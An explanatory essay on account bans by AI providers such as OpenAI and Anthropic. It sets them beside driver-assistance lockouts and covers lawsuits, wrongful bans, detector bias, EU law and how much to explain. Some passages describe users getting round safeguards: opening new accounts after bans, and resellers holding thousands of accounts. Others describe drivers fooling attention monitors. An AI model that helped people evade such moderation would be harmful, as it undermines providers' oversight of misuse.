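The parents of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, according to Fortune (2026). Families of victims then filed seven lawsuits in California. Other plaintiffs, including school staff and students, filed 30 more in September, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

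British Columbia itself sued later that month. The province argues in its filing that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By then, OpenAI had asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools.

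OpenAI refused to give the chats to the province, and in October it went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company has also lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

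### When the danger lies outside the product

Locking a driver out of a car's driver-assistance system prevents over-reliance on it for the rest of the trip, but someone planning a shooting can carry it out without a chatbot. Even if the ban had kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT completely, it would not have taken away a gun or warned anyone at the school.

The ban may also have made her harder to recognise. In its 2024 filing, OpenAI said an automated system tracks each account's history of violations. A new account would presumably start with an empty history unless the company linked it to the old one. Without that link, an employee who read a disturbing chat on her second account would not have known that OpenAI had already banned her over violence.

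Leaving the first account open would have helped only if someone had kept watching it and was prepared to act. OpenAI's staff had already read chats that alarmed some of them, but the company did not call the police. That decision probably mattered more than the ban. If OpenAI had told the police in June 2025, it could have closed the account knowing that someone else knew of the danger. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack.

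One terrible case also can't show where to set the threshold for calling the police. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year over violent chats, and five of them would go on to attack someone. If it reported them all, the police would have to look into 9,995 people who would not attack anyone. If it reported only the 500 who seemed most dangerous, at least 495 of the reports would still be about people who wouldn't, and it might miss some of the five.

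### What bans still achieve

A ban can be worthwhile even if determined people get round it, because they have to spend time and money on new accounts and may give themselves away when they return. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a group that had studied how Facebook enforces its rules and kept backup accounts there, which it would not have needed to do if Facebook never banned anyone.

The Stop News operation is some evidence that enforcement can change a group's behaviour. VIGINUM, a French government agency, found that the group used drastically fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. But the publicity may have mattered more than the bans.

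Enforcement can also produce leads. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp and later passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

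However, these leads came from watching accounts, which investigators can't do after a ban. They learn most if they wait to close an account until they have found out who is behind it and told anyone who needs to know. They can't wait if the model is giving that person dangerous help.

The published cases suggest that bans burden well-organised groups more than they stop them. But the cases probably make bans look less effective than they are, because groups that give up after their first ban don't appear among those that return. The cases also contain very little information about ordinary users. Anthropic received no appeal for more than 96% of the accounts it banned in early 2026. Their owners may have stopped misusing AI, moved to another chatbot or opened new accounts, and many of the accounts may have belonged to bots.

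### The missing figures

Knowing how many people break the rules again after a warning, and how many return after a ban, would be much more informative than knowing the number of bans.

OpenAI should be able to calculate how often users violate its rules again after a first warning, since its system already records violations and sends warnings automatically. It could report what share of users who received a first warning in a given month committed another confirmed violation within 90 days. It would also need to report violations per day of use, in case people use ChatGPT less after a warning. As in the Facebook study of deleted comments, the best comparison would be with users whose conduct fell just short of a warning.

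A return rate should count people or groups instead of accounts, or a single reseller with 20,000 accounts would dominate the result. It should also separate returns by the reason for the ban and by what people do when they come back, because a student who returns for help with an essay is much less worrying than someone who returns to plan an attack.

A company can count only the banned users it catches returning. It could estimate how many it misses by using two unrelated methods of recognising people. Suppose one method finds 300 banned people with new accounts, the other finds 200, and 60 people are on both lists. The second method has found a fifth of the people on the first list. If it finds a fifth of all returning users, there are about 1,000 in total, of whom the company has identified only 440. The true number would probably be higher, because people careful enough to escape one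 method are likely to escape the other.

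## Who is penalised wrongly, and what users say

Companies count the accounts they ban but not how many they ban by mistake, so users' reports are often the only evidence of what went wrong. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed drivers about lockouts, but for chatbots and APIs the evidence is mostly complaints on forums and in the press.

### What drivers say about lockouts

In 2021, the IIHS surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used one of three driver-assistance systems: Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Only the first two could lock drivers out. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports that 44% of Super Cruise users and 39% of Autopilot users said their system had at some point shut off during a drive and would not switch back on.

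According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), some of these drivers had confused a brief interruption with a lockout. The question made this easy to do because it did not mention inattention. Twenty people gave reasons unrelated to misuse, such as bad weather or steering by hand. Without them, the shares fall to about 40% for Super Cruise and 33% for Autopilot. Roughly a third of the drivers who reported a lockout didn't say they knew the cause. If they were mistaken as often as those who did, the shares fall further, to about 39% and 29%.

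Many regular users have therefore been locked out at least once, though not necessarily often. Most of the Tesla drivers had owned their cars for more than two years, and a single lockout in that time was enough for them to answer yes.

Drivers mostly blamed distraction or having their hands off the wheel for the lockouts. Two Super Cruise users had let go to pick up food they had dropped. Twenty-five Super Cruise users said the cause was having their hands off the wheel, although the system allows hands-free driving under certain conditions. Some may have been driving where those conditions did not apply. Others may have misunderstood the reason for the lockout and wrongly concluded that they needed to hold the wheel rather than watch the road.

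Nine Autopilot users, about 12% of those who reported a lockout, said the sensor had failed to detect their hands on the wheel. These reports could be excuses, but cameras in MIT's month-long study of Tesla drivers recorded the same problem.

Drivers minded lockouts much more than attention reminders:

| Opinion | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat annoyed by reminders they had received | 18% | 22% |
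| At least somewhat annoyed by lockouts they had experienced | 54% | 54% |
| Reminders are extremely helpful (all users) | 56% | 57% |
| Lockouts are extremely helpful (all users) | 45% | 43% |
| Lockouts are extremely helpful (users who had experienced one) | 39% | 32% |

These figures imply that about half of the drivers who had never been locked out considered lockouts extremely helpful. People may think less of a penalty after receiving it, or the drivers who were locked out may have been less keen on supervision to begin with.

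Support for lockouts is probably somewhat weaker than the survey suggests. The researchers explained the purpose of lockouts before asking whether they were helpful, and few people will say they oppose making drivers pay attention. The survey also excluded 256 people who said they never or almost never used their system, so it missed anyone who had given it up in irritation. Still, IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), which covers a separate survey of more than 1,000 drivers, also found that people preferred these systems to have safeguards.

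Drivers disagreed about whether reminders had changed their habits. Among Autopilot users who had been doing something else when a reminder came, 36% said they now did such things less often and 19% said more often. Among Super Cruise users, the figures were 7% and 10%. A few drivers admitted fooling the monitor, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

### What Tesla drivers said in interviews

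In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. They recruited people through owners' forums and social media, and 91% were men. The interviews explain how a problem arises but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Several drivers described losing assistance, or nearly losing it, while they were supervising the car. One had a hand resting on the wheel, but the car did not register it. Another was wearing sunglasses, so the camera could not tell where the driver was looking. A third had two strikes out of five and said the camera reacted to any device in the hand, even one showing a map. "I didn't buy a car to get a strike out," the driver complained. However, detecting a handheld phone would not be a false positive under Tesla's current rule, which forbids holding anything during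 hands-free driving.

Some lockouts had nothing to do with attention. One driver sped up briefly to make room for a lane change and was locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which owners call "Autopilot jail". Another had learned to avoid this by switching Autopilot off, speeding past the other cars and switching it on again. This is an example of displacement, because the driver still sped but did so without Autopilot. The account comes from only one person and concerns speeding, but it makes Musk's similar claim about texting easier to believe because the driver, unlike Musk, doesn't sell cars.

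During the hand check, drivers who turned the wheel to prove they were holding it sometimes turned it too hard and switched off the automated steering. One pointed out that this could happen in the middle of a bend.

### Bans without a reason

Nobody seems to have surveyed banned chatbot users in the same way. Forum posts show what goes wrong but not how often, and people who deserved a ban also have reason to claim they didn't. OpenAI's staff generally decline to discuss individual cases in public because that would mean discussing private account information, so readers hear only the user's side.

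Many users complain that they weren't told which rule they were accused of breaking. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan says that OpenAI closed the account in March 2026 and rejected an appeal within 24 hours, both times without naming a rule. A business customer in *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation* filed a request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to find out the reason for the ban, and reports getting no answer.

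Users who are given no reason for a closure guess at one. In the post *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user suspected that OpenAI's software had mistaken commands for moving a server for an attack. In November 2026, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber who lost a $200-a-month account wondered whether connecting through VPN servers in different regions was the cause, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). The subscriber had joined one of OpenAI's cybersecurity access programmes and protected the account with a physical security key, but it was still closed suddenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports from that weekend as unverified.

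Someone who blames a ban on their VPN, when the real cause was a prompt, will stop using the VPN and repeat the violation on their next account.

### Appeals that contradict each other

In *Account Deactivated*, a user reports losing a three-year-old account and more than 30 custom chatbots on 9 July 2026. OpenAI first replied that the closure was an error and that it would restore access. Two days later, it said it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning" and would consider no more appeals, but the account was still closed. If the user's report is correct, one part of OpenAI's process had decided on a warning or no penalty, while another kept enforcing a ban.

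OpenAI has confirmed at least one batch of mistaken suspensions. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, records that OpenAI suspended a number of accounts by accident on 5 June 2026 and restored them in less than three hours. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) claims to have been affected and to have appealed at once, but to have lost the appeal before OpenAI found the fault. According to Madbaron, OpenAI restored the accounts of people who had not appealed, but not of those who had already lost an appeal.

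OpenAI's staff disputed this, saying that the company had banned Madbaron a day before the accidental suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the staff also said that support cannot reverse a final decision or start a second review, which is a bad rule for a company whose detectors sometimes fail. When OpenAI discovers that a detector was faulty, it should reopen every decision that relied on it, including appeals it has already rejected.

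A delayed reply can be as bad as a refusal. A Google customer in *Got banned from Antigravity for using OpenCode* had waited 16 days for a reply that Google had promised within 72 hours, and had bought a Claude subscription in the meantime. Sunil, in *Paid Pro Subscriber Banned Instantly for Testing Opencode OAuth*, received a stock answer about forbidden prompts, although the dispute was about connecting through another company's coding tool. Anthropic has also restricted such tools, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that an Anthropic employee acknowledged that the company had automatically banned some accounts in error while doing so.

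Several of these users had just paid. Balakhonov reports in *Account Deactivated in Error* buying a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription on 4 March 2026 and immediately losing access. The business customer who asked for a reason under the GDPR says OpenAI never refunded the subscription. A refund would cost the company little and remove any suspicion that it gains from bans.

### Penalties for what other people did

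Balakhonov, a developer in the UK, suspected that OpenAI's real reason for taking away his personal subscription was the activity of people using his applications. He wrote that he could not control where those people were and had not known that their activity might cause a problem.

Employees face the same risk from colleagues. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. The notice cited a usage policy violation without naming the rule, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours, apparently because the suspension was a false positive. The suspension had also attracted a lot of publicity by then. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO and issues warning* adds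 that the company received no warning.

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to emails about their suspended Claude accounts. The email seemed to be about the individual, so alpinisme searched recent chats for an offence. Colleagues realised that Anthropic had suspended the whole company only when they compared notes. Nobody had told the administrators, who were best placed to find a culprit if there was one.

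### Whom the detectors misread

A detector can be accurate on average and still be unfair to one group. If it wrongly flags 10.5% of a group that makes up 5% of users, and 0.5% of everyone else, its overall false-positive rate is 1%, so a company that looks only at the average will miss the problem. Requiring several strikes does not help much, because the detector wrongly flags the same people repeatedly.

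Faces are the best-documented example. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) took models trained on public collections of driver images and tested them on a more representative set that included dark-skinned people. Two of the models were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on a third collection looked accurate overall but failed systematically on certain groups. The results show that a carmaker cannot assume a system tested on one population will work on another, though they don't give an error rate for any car on sale because these were research models.

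Glasses cause similar problems. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) cites several studies in which monitoring based on the face or eyes was less accurate for people who wore glasses. Over a third of Australians wear prescription glasses full-time, but only 47% of the reviewed studies that monitored drivers this way reported including people with glasses.

In China, drivers with small eyes have complained that their cars' monitoring systems classify them as asleep. CnEVPost reported that a user of Xpeng's assisted driving lost points on a driver rating because the camera system classified him as distracted. "I really just have small eyes," he said. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* found the same complaint about General Motors, Nio and Voyah cars, one of which blew cold air at a driver's face in winter to keep him awake. An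 engineer thought the systems probably did not recognise some types of face.

In MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued*, a Xiaomi owner says his car sometimes alerted him more than 20 times in a trip but never did this to his sister. Xiaomi told him he could turn the fatigue alert off, which works while the alert is only a nuisance. If a misreading also led to a lockout like the one in China's 2025 draft standard, he might be unable to use driver assistance at all.

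Checking for hands on the wheel avoids some of these errors but creates others. A driver with arthritis or a weak arm may find it hard to keep nudging the wheel. Neither the IIHS survey nor the Tesla interviews broke down false alarms by disability.

Text filters have also treated groups unequally. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Much of the bias came from the people who had labelled the training examples. Labellers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Filters for malware or biological weapons detect different content, so they may not have the same gap.

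Occupation probably matters more for those filters. Security testers, toxicologists and crime novelists have innocent reasons to write requests that resemble misuse. AI companies do not appear to publish error rates by occupation, dialect or language. They could measure these rates fairly cheaply by collecting harmless requests from, say, 1,000 people in each of several professions and counting how many their filters flag.

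Identity checks can also lead to unequal treatment. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian passport* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, who lost his account as soon as he uploaded his passport. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Other Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported the same thing. Anthropic's list of supported countries does not mention nationality, and the company had not commented.

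EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) says that Anthropic's new rules, in force since 12 November, depend on where people are and who controls a company. Some people with Chinese passports reported losing their accounts after a check, while others kept theirs. A passport is weak evidence of where somebody lives, and for emigrants it indicates the wrong country.

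### What sudden loss costs

Most drivers who are locked out just have to steer for themselves, but a chatbot ban can take away years of work as well as the tool. Users in the complaints above lost diaries, business notes and software agents that their own customers relied on. Little of this loss makes anyone safer. Closing access to the model stops misuse through that account, but withholding a person's old diary entries usually prevents no harm. At least one of the banned Russian users could still export his chats from Claude.

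Disabled people may lose more than other users when they are banned. A blind person may use a chatbot to describe photographs or read a letter, and someone with dyslexia may use it for every email at work. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with it than their colleagues and more likely to recommend it. There seems to be no research on what happens when a company bans a disabled user. An employer would normally have to consider a disabled worker's needs before taking away equipment, but an automated ban takes effect before anyone knows the user has them.

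The research on companion chatbots is better, although it concerns changes companies made for all users. In February 2023, Replika, an app that lets people create an AI companion, removed erotic role play. Users said their companions had become cold or turned into somebody else, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services.

De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In further experiments, users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products they owned. This is good evidence that the grief was real, but it doesn't show how long the grief lasted or whether some people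 were eventually better off.

OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that users' lack of choice was a major reason their private disappointment became an organised protest. The posts came from people using the campaign's hashtag, so the study describes the most attached users rather than typical ones.

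A banned user loses the companion with even less warning than these users had, and is also accused of wrongdoing. A sudden ban would do the most harm to the over-reliant users whom a provider would most want to wean off a companion. If the offence was not dangerous, a provider could reduce an adult's access gradually, as Character.AI did with teenagers, and check for signs of a crisis before closing the account.

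### What the EU's rules require

A fair procedure would tell users what they are accused of, let them respond, have a person review serious cases and keep the penalty in proportion to the offence. It would also give notice unless waiting is dangerous, as when a user is planning an attack. OpenAI, for example, gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete an age check before it disables their accounts.

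The EU's Digital Services Act turns some of these principles into law, but it was written mainly for services that host what users post.

| Article | What the company must do | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give specific reasons for a restriction, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and how to challenge it | Hosting services of any size |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone | Online platforms, except small companies |
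| 23 | Suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period | Online platforms, except small companies |

A hosting service stores information for its users, and an online platform, such as a social network, is clearly a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public, so Articles 20 and 23 apply more naturally to features such as publicly shared chats than to the chatbot itself. It is less clear whether storing someone's chats makes a company a hosting service. The Act does not cover a car that switches off its own steering assistance.

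Article 17 also covers only restrictions based on information the user provided that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. It might cover a ban for a forbidden prompt, but probably not a ban because of a passport or an apparent link to another account. Those are among the bans that baffle users most.

Article 23 is the closest the Act comes to a rule on strikes. It requires platforms to weigh the number of violations, their share of everything the person has posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intentions. Platforms must also publish their policy, with examples and the length of suspensions. Tesla's strikeouts would meet only the last requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic weigh severity but publish no scale.

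The GDPR may help where the Act does not. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, and gives that person the right to human intervention and to contest the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. It found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Losing a job is more serious than losing access to a chatbot, so a court might not extend the ruling to a hobbyist, but a freelancer who earns a living through an API would have a stronger case.

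### How much to explain

Providers object that giving detailed reasons for a ban helps abusers adapt. If OpenAI told a banned malware developer which of 200 prompts had triggered the detector, the developer could change that prompt and try again from another account. The objection is serious when the detector is easy to fool and the harm is great.

The argument for keeping reasons secret is much weaker for other bans. Telling someone they were banned over a passport, a payment or a forbidden coding tool reveals almost nothing that a determined evader couldn't learn with a second account. Operators of large networks already learn what triggers detection by watching which of their accounts survive. Honest users have only one account and can't learn this way, so secrecy harms them most, even though it isn't aimed at them. The Digital Services Act partly reflects this difference, since it doesn't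 require reasons for removing deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

There is also some evidence that explanations reduce later violations. For *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts. People who got an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed, and automated explanations worked about as well as ones from human moderators. The study was not a randomised trial, and forums that explain removals may differ in other ways. Most of the rules were mundane ones that people break by accident, so the result is a better guide to a first warning for spam than to a ban over weapons.

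A company can usually give the rule, the approximate date and the kind of activity without revealing how it detected the violation. The person who was moving a server would have known what to dispute if the notice had read "Your account was used on 3 March to request working malware." If even that is too risky, an independent reviewer could see the prompt and the detection method without passing either on to the user. Article 21 of the Act already lets users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies, though the company does not have to follow their decisions.
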